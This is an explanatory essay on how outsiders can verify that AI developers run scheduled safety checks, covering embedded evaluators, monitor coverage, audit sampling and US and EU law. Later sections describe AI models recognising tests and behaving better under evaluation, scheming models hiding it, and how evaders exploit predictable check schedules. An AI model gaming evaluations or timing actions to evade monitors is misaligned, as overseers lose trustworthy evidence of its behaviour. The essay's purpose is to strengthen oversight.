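Rules about whom evaluators may speak to could also keep them from learning about skipped checks. Apollo can talk freely to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who knows about a skipped check may not be approved, and may not want OpenAI to learn of the conversation.

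Critics argue that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the evaluators' teams. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, was its technical contact for two of the outside researchers on the Hugging Face investigation. He said the company was quietly walking back an "awkward overpromise". He has a dispute with his former employer, but the published terms support his main point.

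Other critics doubt that embedding can work even on good terms. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk end up going for Friday drinks with the staff, and then find it hard to criticise their friends. METR discloses that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company staff, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Experts without any such ties would be hard to find in a field of a few dozen organisations.

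The developers limit evaluators' access mainly because a model's design and training data are valuable, and an evaluator could take them to a competitor. Anthropic adds that malicious users could exploit some safety information if it became public. OpenAI says that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

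These reasons justify some limits, but not all of them. Apollo Research points out that some information, such as training data, is valuable only in bulk. A developer can protect it by keeping the analysis on its own hardware and restricting how much data leaves. A single clever training method is harder to protect, because an evaluator can remember it. But neither kind of secret is a reason to stop an evaluator from asking an engineer whether last Monday's test took place.

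The most important criticism for verifying scheduled checks comes from thezvi, who objects that none of the four assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR's assignment comes closest, because METR will have the monitoring records for one training run and could look for gaps in them.

### Whether the monitors cover every deployment

Someone also has to make sure that the schedule covers every system that needs checking. Suppose the imaginary developer runs 50 separate deployments of its agents, but the hourly scan reads the logs of only 46. Even if all 8,760 scans run on time and every hash verifies, the developer has left 8% of its deployments unwatched all year.

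Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that testing a finished model can't reveal some things, such as the coverage of a company's monitors. It cites METR for the broader point that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, describes a pilot exercise that assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR also stated that, except where the report notes otherwise, no company redacted anything else that was important to the conclusions. Such a statement helps readers who can't see the redacted text, and a witness to a scheduled check could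 make one too.

In a later review, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine its monitors directly. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the reviewers found several new vulnerabilities, at least one of which could have left agents' actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations said they had not verified the fixes.

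The review shows that outsiders can find gaps in coverage that a company's own staff have missed. It doesn't show how much went unmonitored in practice, because agents may never have exploited the vulnerabilities. The public also knows much less about the findings than OpenAI does. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

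The findings also go out of date quickly. The researchers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of monitors but haven't settled its scope.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. It lists monitoring of internal agents as one of the three areas to cover first. Continuous assessment would suit a system that changes every few weeks much better than a single visit.

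An embedded evaluator checking coverage at the imaginary developer needs a list of deployments from someone outside the monitoring team. The finance department knows which accounts are billed for computing, the security team knows which accounts may call the model, and each product team knows what it has launched. If the three lists together contain 50 deployments and the scan's register contains 46, the evaluator can ask about the other four. The evaluator would still miss a deployment that appears on none of the lists, and so should report which lists were used.

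### A specification for one Monday test

A witness to a single test needs far less access than an evaluator looking for misaligned behaviour. The evidence the developer has to share outside the company is mostly hashes, times and counts, none of which would help a competitor. Confidentiality is therefore little reason to refuse such a witness.

The specification below is for Monday 18 January 2027, when the beacon selects 400 questions from the bank of 4,000. The regulator draws the witness at random from an approved list and pays a fixed fee from a fund to which all developers contribute. A second person later repeats the comparisons for about one test in five.

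**See.** The witness arrives before 09:00 and watches these steps:

- The deployment team shows which model version is serving customers, and with which filters.
- The test machine loads the weights and produces an attestation that includes their hash. The witness compares this with the hash for the version in service.
- The beacon publishes its value, which the witness reads on their own device. The test software then selects the questions.
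- The test runs to the end. The witness notes every crash, restart and manual intervention.
- The software hashes the results file before anyone edits it.

The witness may also speak privately to anyone who helps to run the test.

**Hold.** The witness leaves with their own copy of the following, and the developer keeps the full results for the auditor:

- the hashes of the protocol, question bank, weights and results file;
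- the beacon value, and the start and finish times;
- the number of answers in the results file, and the number of requests that the host counted, which the host sends directly to the witness;
- the score, and the witness's own notes.

**Sign.** Before leaving, the witness signs a statement with a key that the developer doesn't control, and sends it to the regulator and the public log. The statement contains:

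- the hashes, times, counts and score;
- each step that the witness saw in person, and each one that they accepted on someone else's word;
- every departure from the protocol;
- every request for access that the developer refused, and whether any redaction affects the conclusions;
- anything that staff said about other runs, in a confidential part for the regulator, marked as unconfirmed;
- any payment from the developer, or personal ties to its staff.

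The signature covers one run on one morning. The witness shouldn't sign any statement that the model is safe, that the questions were good, or that the developer ran the test on the other 51 Mondays.

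## How an audit tests a year of checks, and what the law requires

A witness who watched the Monday test on 18 January 2027 can vouch only for that run. An auditor has to judge all 52 Mondays, usually months later and mostly from records. Suppose that in January 2028 the regulator appoints an auditor, independent of the imaginary developer, to check the claim that the developer ran the test as specified every Monday in 2027.

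The auditor starts from the worksheet for that claim, which lists the protocol, the 52 dates, the records and the decision rule. Zhao advises auditors to agree on the decision rule with the operator before examining any records. Otherwise the two sides may argue about whether a run that finished at 00:20 on Tuesday counts when both already know how the answer will affect the verdict.

### Tracing in three directions

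Next, the auditor obtains the register of expected runs as it stood before the year began, either from the regulator or from the developer, whose copy the auditor checks against the published hash. An amendment counts only if outside evidence, such as a timestamp, shows that the developer made it before the affected run was due.

Auditors then compare the register, the developer's records and independent sources. The direction of each comparison determines whether it tests occurrence (the recorded runs happened) or completeness (the records include every run).

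| Start from | Look for | What a mismatch may mean | Property tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 52 runs in the register | A results file for each | The developer skipped a run, or lost or withheld its record | Completeness |
| The developer's results files | The same questions and answers in the host's log | The developer invented or altered answers | Occurrence |
| The host's log | A results file that accounts for every request | The developer ran the test several times and reported one run | Completeness |

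Zhao notes that financial auditors also use the third direction when they trace from outside confirmations into a company's books. An auditor of scheduled checks can also use the first direction, because the schedule lists what should have happened.

Suppose the auditor finds no results file for run 31, due on 2 August, but the host's log contains 400 requests from the test account that morning. The developer apparently ran the test, so the auditor shouldn't report a skipped run. If the host kept the answers, the auditor can grade them. If the model complied with 6% of the requests, twice its usual rate, the developer will have to explain why the results file is missing. If instead the host's log is complete and shows no requests that day, the test did not run on that host.

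The auditor should make these comparisons with a separate program. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence* argues that a checker should share no code with the software that made the records, because otherwise the auditor is relying on that software's maker. The post also recommends ending each log with a marker, so that a missing marker would reveal that someone had cut off the last entries.

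### How many runs to examine closely

A program can make all these comparisons for every run. People have to do other work, such as reading the answers to check whether the grading software scored them properly. At one minute per answer, reading one run takes 6 hours 40 minutes and reading the whole year takes about 347 hours, so the auditor will probably examine only a sample.

Suppose that *k* of *N* runs are false and the auditor picks *m* runs at random. The probability that the sample includes at least one false run is

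P = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *m*) / C(*N*, *m*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only genuine runs.

There are about 15.8 billion ways to choose 10 of the 52 runs. If five runs are false, about 5.2 billion of those samples, or 33%, avoid all five, so the auditor has a 67% chance of catching at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes 23 runs, or about 153 hours of reading.

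| False runs among the 52 | Chance of catching one with 10 sampled | Chance with 23 sampled | Sample needed for 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 19% | 44% | 50 |
| 2 | 35% | 69% | 40 |
| 5 | 67% | 95% | 23 |
| 10 | 91% | 99.9% | 13 |

Sampling works well only when many runs are false. It is an even worse way to look for a single missing run. If one of the year's 8,760 hourly scans has no record, an auditor who looks up 100 scans at random has a 1.1% chance of noticing. When a register exists, there is no good reason to sample for missing records, because a simple program can compare all 8,760 scan numbers with the register almost instantly and is certain to find the gap.

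Having more runs doesn't make sampling much harder if the share of false ones stays the same. If 1% of the hourly scans were false, a sample of about 290 would give a 95% chance of catching at least one.

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises a false run when examining it. If examination exposes only half of the false runs, a sample of 23 has a 72% chance of catching at least one of the five, rather than 95%. The records from the host, the timestamp authority and the witnesses therefore matter as much as the size of the sample. The auditor should draw the sample only after the developer has handed over all 52 files, so that the developer can't alter the chosen ones first.

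An auditor who knows where trouble is likely can do better than a purely random sample. In the earlier example, the imaginary developer updated its model shortly before six of the Mondays. The auditor could examine the runs from all six, which would include any false ones among them, plus 17 chosen at random from the other 46. If all five false runs are among those 46, the chance of catching at least one is 91%, compared with 95% with a purely random sample.

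For each run in the sample, the auditor recomputes the hashes, selects the questions again from the beacon value, regrades the answers and talks to the staff who were on duty. For a few runs, the auditor might also have the test repeated on the saved model.

### What a clean sample can support

Ten clean runs are weaker evidence than people tend to assume. If 12 of the 52 runs were false, a random sample of 10 would still miss all of them just over 5% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, an auditor who finds 10 clean runs can therefore rule out 13 or more false runs, but not 12. With 23 clean runs, the auditor can rule out five or more, but not four.

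Under Zhao's method, which deliberately leaves sampling aside, a verdict of "supported" requires evidence that every action in scope conformed. One false run in a sample is therefore enough to contradict the developer's claim, but supporting it requires evidence that all 52 runs were clean. The auditor could report that the automatic comparisons matched for all 52 runs and that a closer look at 23 found nothing wrong, so that readers can see which part of the conclusion rests on a sample.

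Zhao also wants the report to list a lost log as a separate finding about record-keeping. For run 31, the developer would therefore be criticized for the missing file even if the host's log showed that the test took place.

### European rules on logs and assessments

Few laws would give an auditor the records needed for this procedure. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. As Zhao reports, an amending regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed this duty. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

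Article 12 would not by itself let an outsider tell that a particular check took place. It concerns events that a system records automatically, so a monitoring scan by separate software might not appear in the log. Zhao points out that it also doesn't specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence* interprets the law as requiring records that a stranger can verify. That would be a sensible aim, but it goes beyond what the wording Zhao quotes requires.

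Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, was still a final draft when Zhao checked in September 2026, and had been at stage 50.20 of the approval process since 28 August. A European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was also awaiting approval. Zhao would like standards like these to require a second writer for each type of consequential action and routine comparison of the two records. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force already requires tamper-evident audit records for AI agents, but its minimum fields don't include details such as the recipient of an email.

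The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a risk assessment at least every 12 months, so a verifier knows roughly when to expect a record. Article 12 gives no such indication. The interval doesn't prove that anyone did the assessment, so an outsider would also need a dated report and some evidence of the work behind it.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois has gone further with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as Senate Bill 315. The act requires certain developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and hire an independent auditor every year to test their compliance. It applies these duties to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The framework and audit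 duties both start on 1 January 2028, but the audit duty starts 90 days after a developer first meets these criteria if that is later.

The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), calls the Act the first US law to mandate third-party audits for large AI developers. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, so DLA Piper (2026), another firm, goes too far in calling the Act the only US AI law that requires such audits. Cooley (2026) sees the Act as part of a shift in regulation from having companies document how they manage risk to having them show that their procedures work.

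Whether the audit covers a scheduled check depends on the developer's framework. If the developer commits there to a misuse test every Monday, the auditor has to consider whether it ran those tests. A commitment only to "regular testing" gives the auditor no set number of tests to check for. The Act lets the developer choose how specific to be, so a cautious legal department may well prefer the vaguer wording. The developer can also change the framework later, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

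The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to review materials on its premises. If those restrictions also stopped the auditor from recording file hashes, the auditor could not show later which files the developer had produced. The developer could safely allow the auditor to record hashes, because they reveal nothing useful about the model.

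The auditor's report must describe the methods used, the kinds of information reviewed and the developer's internal controls. Mainly, it must state whether the developer "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. The Act's definitions cover neither phrase. A developer that ran 51 tests out of 52 might have substantially complied, and the auditor might consider the missing test too minor to mention. Under Zhao's rule, by contrast, one missed test contradicts the claim that the developer ran the test every week.

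The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, but the Act sets no deadline for the audit itself. The developer must also keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The audit provisions contain no similar rule for the raw test records. If the developer deletes those after six months, an auditor who arrives in January can examine only the second half of the previous year.

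An outsider in Illinois will therefore get an independent, signed opinion on the developer's conduct. That is much better than the developer's word, but it won't show whether the test on 2 August took place unless the auditor chooses to list every run. State officials may get a little more information. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, the developer must send them a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Officials could notice a missing summary, but the public could not, because the summaries are exempt from disclosure under the state's freedom of information law.

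### California, New York and other proposals

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act resemble the Illinois law in most other respects, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as substantially harmonised. According to Latham & Watkins, the California and New York laws also require developers to publish a framework and transparency reports, and to report critical safety incidents. Neither requires an independent audit, so outsiders have to rely on what the developer publishes to find out whether a given check took place.

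Employees may provide some protection by reporting skipped tests. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California's law lets certain employees sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a problem, which could help an engineer who reports that the developer skipped a test.

California legislators have also considered AB 1405, a bill under which AI auditors would enrol with the state. A public list could make bad auditors easier to identify, but it would not provide evidence about any particular check. DLA Piper describes a federal discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act", under which the government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system.

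### What happened when New York City required a yearly audit

New York City's experience shows how a yearly audit requirement can fail. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor. Since July 2023, employers in the city may use certain automated hiring tools only if an auditor has tested them within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tools.

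The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

Few companies published audits. By mid-September 2023, Fleischer-Black had found public results from five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). In a larger search, reported in *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students examined 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

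It would be natural to conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, but the evidence doesn't show that. Wright and colleagues give seven possible explanations for a missing audit or notice:

- The employer uses no automated hiring tool.
- It uses one but has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has had an audit but chosen not to publish the results.
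- It sends the notice to applicants by email or post.
- It has published the documents somewhere hard to find.

Only some of these are violations. The third is especially hard to check, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it heavily, for example by giving its score more weight than any other factor. Two employers using identical software can therefore have different duties, and an applicant can't see how much weight either gives to the score. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others break the law.

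Zhao's lemma about identical records applies here too, because an employer with no tool and an employer with an unaudited one can both leave no public evidence. In New York, nobody outside the company knows whether an audit is due, whereas a verifier of the Monday test knows that a record is due.

Employers also had reasons not to publish their audits. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for a continuing violation at $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case could cost much more. Publishing a bad audit could help someone bring such a case. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that 96% of the 386 ratios in the first study's reports were above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but employers with worse results may have kept them private, much as some air monitors recorded less when pollution was likely to be high.

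The city kept no central collection of audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for them and had found 116, in 44 reports, by November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. Over 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, though much of it may fall outside the law. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the evidence of the earlier one. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a copy, so they had to leave it out of their data.

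Even the audits that did appear depended heavily on the auditor's judgement. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules don't specify how an auditor should get access to the tool or what evidence to collect. An audit could also leave out data from certain periods, as long as it disclosed the omission.

### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's report, published in December 2025, found that enforcement was poor. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city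 relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to its public hotline never reached the right department.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the city did not routinely monitor whether employers carried out their yearly audits, or identify the dates of those audits. For employers that had already published one audit, a clerk with a list of 32 companies and their audit dates could have found the overdue ones in an afternoon. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells bias audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, but their account is broadly consistent with DLA Piper's.

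The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the review could reveal poor audits but not missing ones. The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would have seen none even if most employers were ignoring the law. The city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to monitor the yearly requirement. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues had written in 2024 that the law gave the city no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller found that the city had this power and rarely used it.

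Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central collection of audits and rules for preserving old ones. Those changes would keep reports from disappearing, but the city would still not know which employers owed an audit. It could require every employer above a certain size to file a yearly statement listing its hiring tools and how it uses them, or declaring that it has none. Failing to file would then be a violation in itself, and a false declaration would give investigators a specific claim to disprove. Employers would object to the extra paperwork, with some justification, since many would have nothing to declare.

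Illinois should have less trouble with this, because its thresholds for computing power and revenue are much easier to check than how heavily a recruiter relies on a score. From 1 January 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state and renew it every year, which will give officials a list of the companies that must be audited.

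## What a fixed schedule gives away

A published due date lets a verifier notice a missing record. It also lets an evader work out when nobody will be checking.

Suppose a check runs every seven days and a violation leaves traces for two days. An evader who doesn't know the schedule and acts at a random moment will be caught 29% of the time. Anyone who keeps trying will probably be caught eventually, because the chance of escaping *n* times is (5/7)ⁿ, which is 19% for five violations and 3% for ten. But an evader who knows that the check runs at 09:00 on Mondays can act at any time from later that morning until early on Saturday, and the check will never catch the violation.

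| How long the traces last | Chance of catching an evader who doesn't know the schedule | Chance of catching one who does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | 1% | 0% |
| 2 days | 29% | 0% |
| 6 days | 86% | 0% |
| 7 days or more | 100% | 100% |

An operator can therefore keep a fixed schedule and still remove the advantage of knowing it, by making traces last longer than the interval between checks. This can work for the imaginary developer's hourly scan because the scan reads logs. If nobody can alter or delete a log entry for at least an hour, an agent can't escape the scan by timing its actions, and can delay detection by at most an hour.

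The Monday test is much more vulnerable, because it only measures how the model behaves on one morning. If the developer relaxes its filters on Tuesday, Monday's answers won't show it.

An evader may also recognise a check while it is under way, without knowing when it was due. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and made the engine run more cleanly while the test lasted. Testing the cars on unpredictable days would not have exposed this. Conversely, disguising the Monday test would not help if the developer applied its strictest filters to everyone on Mondays.

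### Cleaner air one day in six

US air pollution monitors show how people respond to a published schedule. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) studied monitors that measure particulates, the tiny particles in smoke and dust. (Zou also worked on the study of monitors that stop when bad air is coming.) By the EPA's 1993 figures, a site cost about $41,000 a year if it sampled daily and $21,000 if it sampled every sixth day, so the agency let many sites use the cheaper schedule. At the end of each year, it published the next year's sampling dates.

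The monitors recorded nothing on the other five days, so Zou used readings from a NASA satellite that passed over at about 10:30 each morning. It measured how much particles in the air weakened the sunlight, in squares of 10 by 10 kilometres. In the areas around 1,193 monitoring sites, from 2001 to 2013, the satellite measured 1.6% more particle pollution on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. The five unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another, and pollution dropped only on the monitored day.

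It's hard to think of an innocent cause that runs on a six-day cycle. The cycle also moves through the week, so that over 42 days the sampling falls once on each weekday. Zou still tested for other explanations by looking at places where nobody had a reason to clean up the air for one day:

- At 556 sites that sampled every day, pollution was no lower on the calendar's one-in-six dates.
- More than 800 sites measured hazardous pollutants for which there was no legal limit. Most of them followed the six-day calendar, and they showed no gap either.
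- Another 490 sites stopped sampling during the study. The gap around them was 2.1% while they operated, and it disappeared afterwards, although the calendar continued.

After those sites closed, pollution rose on the former sampling days and barely changed on the others. This suggests that polluters had been emitting less on sampling days without shifting those emissions to other days.

The gap was largest when a county was at risk of failing the national standard. It exceeded 7% after a month in which fine-particle pollution was above the annual standard, and it vanished when the air had recently been clean. Zou could not observe who was responsible, but thinks local governments may have helped coordinate the reductions. They know the recent readings, which factories typically don't, and they suffer if the county fails. Local governments were also about 10% more likely to issue public warnings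 about bad air, which ask people to drive less and save energy, on sampling days than on other days.

A gap as small as 1.6% can matter near a limit. If readings on the ground differed by the same amount, the sampling days would understate the true average by about 1.3%. A county with a true average of 15.1 micrograms per cubic metre would then report 14.9 and meet a limit of 15.

More frequent checks seem to help. Around sites that sampled every third day, the gap was under 0.3% and not statistically significant. But Zou found signs of gaming at the ones far from any monitor that sampled daily.

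### Drink-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

An experiment in the Indian state of Rajasthan compared predictable and unpredictable police checks for drink-driving. Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston, with Nina Singh of the Rajasthan Police, describe it in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2019). The main round covered 183 police stations from September to November 2011, after a pilot with 40 stations in 2010. Police there had hardly ever run such checks before.

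Each local police chief named the three best places to catch drunk drivers. The researchers randomly assigned stations to three groups. Some stations held every checkpoint at the best place, at the same time and, as far as possible, on the same day each week. Others held each night's checkpoint at one of the three places, picked at random. The rest held no checkpoints, for comparison. The researchers also varied the number of checkpoints from one to three a week.

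| Stations | Change in night accidents | Change in night deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All stations with checkpoints | 17% fewer | 25% fewer |
| Rotating checkpoints | 29% fewer | 30% fewer |
| Fixed checkpoints | No significant change | No significant change |

These figures cover the campaign and the 90 days after it. The paper's abstract credits the 17% and 25% reductions to rotating checkpoints alone, but its tables show they apply to all the stations with checkpoints. J-PAL, a research network that runs such experiments, attributes them correctly in its summary, *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*.

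The difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths, so the evidence that rotation works better is stronger for accidents. Night deaths around fixed checkpoints fell by roughly 18%, which could be chance or a real benefit that the experiment was too small to confirm. Rotation may also have had a drawback, as daytime accidents rose by about 10% in areas with rotating checkpoints, possibly because some people started drinking earlier.

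Fixed checkpoints seem to have done worse because drivers learned where the police would be and took another road. Police caught an average of 1.3 drunk car drivers and motorcyclists per checkpoint. That number fell by about 0.1 with each week of the campaign at fixed checkpoints but hardly changed at rotating ones.

Someone who saw only the records from a fixed checkpoint might have concluded that fewer people were driving drunk. Area-wide accident figures, which did not come from the checkpoint, gave little support for that conclusion. Similarly, if the model's score on the Monday test improves over the year, either the model has become safer or someone has learned to prepare for the test.

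At the end of the campaign, police held a checkpoint at the second-best place in each area. Even where all earlier checkpoints had been at the best place, however, they caught fewer drunk drivers than in the comparison areas, so drivers had not simply moved to the next road. Based on their model, the researchers suggest that drivers used the third road, where they didn't expect police, but some of the model's estimates are very imprecise.

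The experiment also varied where the checks took place more than when. For AI monitoring, the closest equivalent would be varying which deployments the developer scans.

### Did the police hold their checkpoints?

The researchers sent surveyors to see whether the checkpoints took place instead of relying on police reports. The surveyors visited 1,565 assigned checkpoints and found that police had held 980 of them, or 63%. Where police turned up, they arrived on time in 55% of cases and stayed until the planned 10 p.m. finish in 72%. A second writer would record missing, late and shortened AI tests in much the same way.

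Police were equally likely to hold fixed and rotating checkpoints, so missed checkpoints don't explain the difference in accidents. They were less likely to hold checkpoints when a station was scheduled for three a week, possibly because officers were tired. An operator that promises more frequent checks should therefore expect to miss more of them unless it adds staff or automates the work.

Incentives made a large difference. Some checkpoints were assigned to teams from a reserve force, a posting its members often saw as a punishment. Their superiors told them that good performance might help them transfer out, and their vehicles carried GPS trackers. These teams were 28 percentage points more likely to hold a checkpoint than officers from the local station. Because the same teams had both the trackers and the prospect of a transfer, the experiment can't separate the two effects.

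### Models that recognise a test

An AI model that doesn't know the schedule can still adjust its behaviour for a test if the questions look like test questions. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) points out that every evaluation assumes a model's behaviour during the test is evidence of its behaviour in use. The paper gives the example of Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, which correctly recognised that it was being tested and decided not to misbehave.

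Estimates of how often this happens vary. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at Apollo Research, put the rate at 1% to 2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for an experimental model. *Evaluation Awareness*, a report by O’Brien from the think tank IAPS, describes leading models as able to distinguish tests from real use with high reliability. The two accounts may be compatible, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Rates calculated from a model's written reasoning could therefore be too low. Rates also depend on the test, so a developer would have to measure its own rate.

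Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and Hobbhahn reports that it can. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers reduced a model's awareness of being in a test, and decreased when they added such awareness. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, and it implies that some models look safer in tests than they would in use.

A simple calculation shows how much a passed test might overstate safety. Suppose that the imaginary developer's model recognises a fraction *r* of the 400 harmful requests as test questions and refuses all of those. If it complies with a fraction *q* of the rest, the test will report

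*s* = (1 − *r*)*q*

so the rate among customers who make the same requests could be as high as *q* = *s*/(1 − *r*). For a test score of 3%, this gives:

| Share of test requests the model recognises | Possible rate in real use |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 3% |
| 20.6% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 30% |

A recognition rate of 25% is enough to cast doubt on a promise by the developer to stay below 4%. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the model refuses every request it recognises as a test and never mistakes a customer's request for one. It also assumes that the test requests the model recognises are as difficult as the others. If the model recognises every test request, the score is no evidence of how it behaves in real use.

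Better records or random dates would not solve this, because the model would recognise the same questions on any other day. Apollo Research (2026) concluded in May that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to the model's internal workings. O'Brien also recommends keeping models' reasoning readable and strengthening safeguards after release. Until such measures exist, a verifier who confirms that the Monday test took place should describe the score as the model's behaviour under test, not as an estimate of how often customers get harmful answers.

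### Testing only before release

Some tests are run only once, shortly before a model's release. Everyone involved in developing the model can anticipate the date, and the test provides little evidence about the months before it.

Suppose the imaginary developer starts using a new model inside the company on 1 March, tests it in the week before release, and releases it on 26 April. The model will have worked for seven of those eight weeks without a test. If it did something harmful in March, the April test would come too late to prevent it.

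Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should assess training runs as well as the finished model. It is mainly concerned with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Researchers need evidence from training to understand how scheming emerges. A test of the final model may not distinguish one that never schemed from one that learned to hide it, since both could give the same answers and so leave identical records.

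The proposal has several limits. Apollo acknowledges that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could. It thinks outsiders can make up for this by specialising in scheming and spreading the research across many developers, but that works only if such assessments become normal practice. Evaluators would also need access to some of a developer's most valuable secrets. Later training may genuinely fix a problem they find in an early version, so customers still need a test of the version they will use.

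The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a broader approach that ties tests to events likely to increase risk. Developers would test a model when it outperforms all earlier ones, during training or afterwards. They would test it again after major changes, such as new tools, and when outside research makes it more capable.

Tying tests to major changes would focus testing when it is most useful, but it makes missing tests harder to notice because nobody knows in advance how many major changes the developer will make. A verifier would need a complete list of those changes and would have to agree with the developer beforehand on what counts as major.

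### The case for fixed schedules

A fixed schedule makes results easier to compare. The Monday test produces 52 scores at equal intervals, so if the score jumps one week, the developer can look for what changed that week. Checks prompted by suspicion don't form such a series. Zou notes a similar problem with pollution inspections, since a leak may have led to the inspection.

If the dates are secret, outsiders also can't tell a skipped check from one that was never due, unless the operator has committed to the dates in a way others can verify later.

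A fixed schedule can also cost less. The EPA chose a regular cycle partly to avoid the administrative costs of random sampling. Staff have to visit the monitors to collect filters, and a laboratory has to analyse them. Zou also doubts that a random calendar drawn up at the start of the year would stay hidden from local polluters. An AI monitoring test that needs staff and reserved computers raises similar difficulties, but an automated log scan can run at any time for about the same cost.

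A public schedule can also help outsiders detect gaming. Zou could find the pollution gap only because the EPA had published its sampling dates and a satellite had measured the air on the other days too. The company that hosts the developer's model could similarly compare how often the model refuses ordinary customers' requests on test days and on other days. If it refused 5% on test days and 4% on others, a random sample of about 6,700 requests from each group would have an 80% chance of revealing the difference. Customers may ask different things on different days of the week, so testing every sixth day, which rotates through the week, would allow a fairer comparison than testing every Monday.

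### When predictable checks deter more

Unpredictable checks don't always deter more violations than predictable ones. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) examines when it is better to announce exactly what inspectors will check, using speeding drivers as the main example.

Suppose police can patrol 10 miles of a 100-mile road and the fine for speeding is $100. If drivers don't know where the police are, they face a 10% chance of a fine at any point, or an expected cost of $10. Drivers who value speeding at $5 will obey the limit along the whole road, but those who value it at $20 will speed everywhere. If the police announce where they are, the drivers who value speeding at $20 will at least slow down for those 10 miles.

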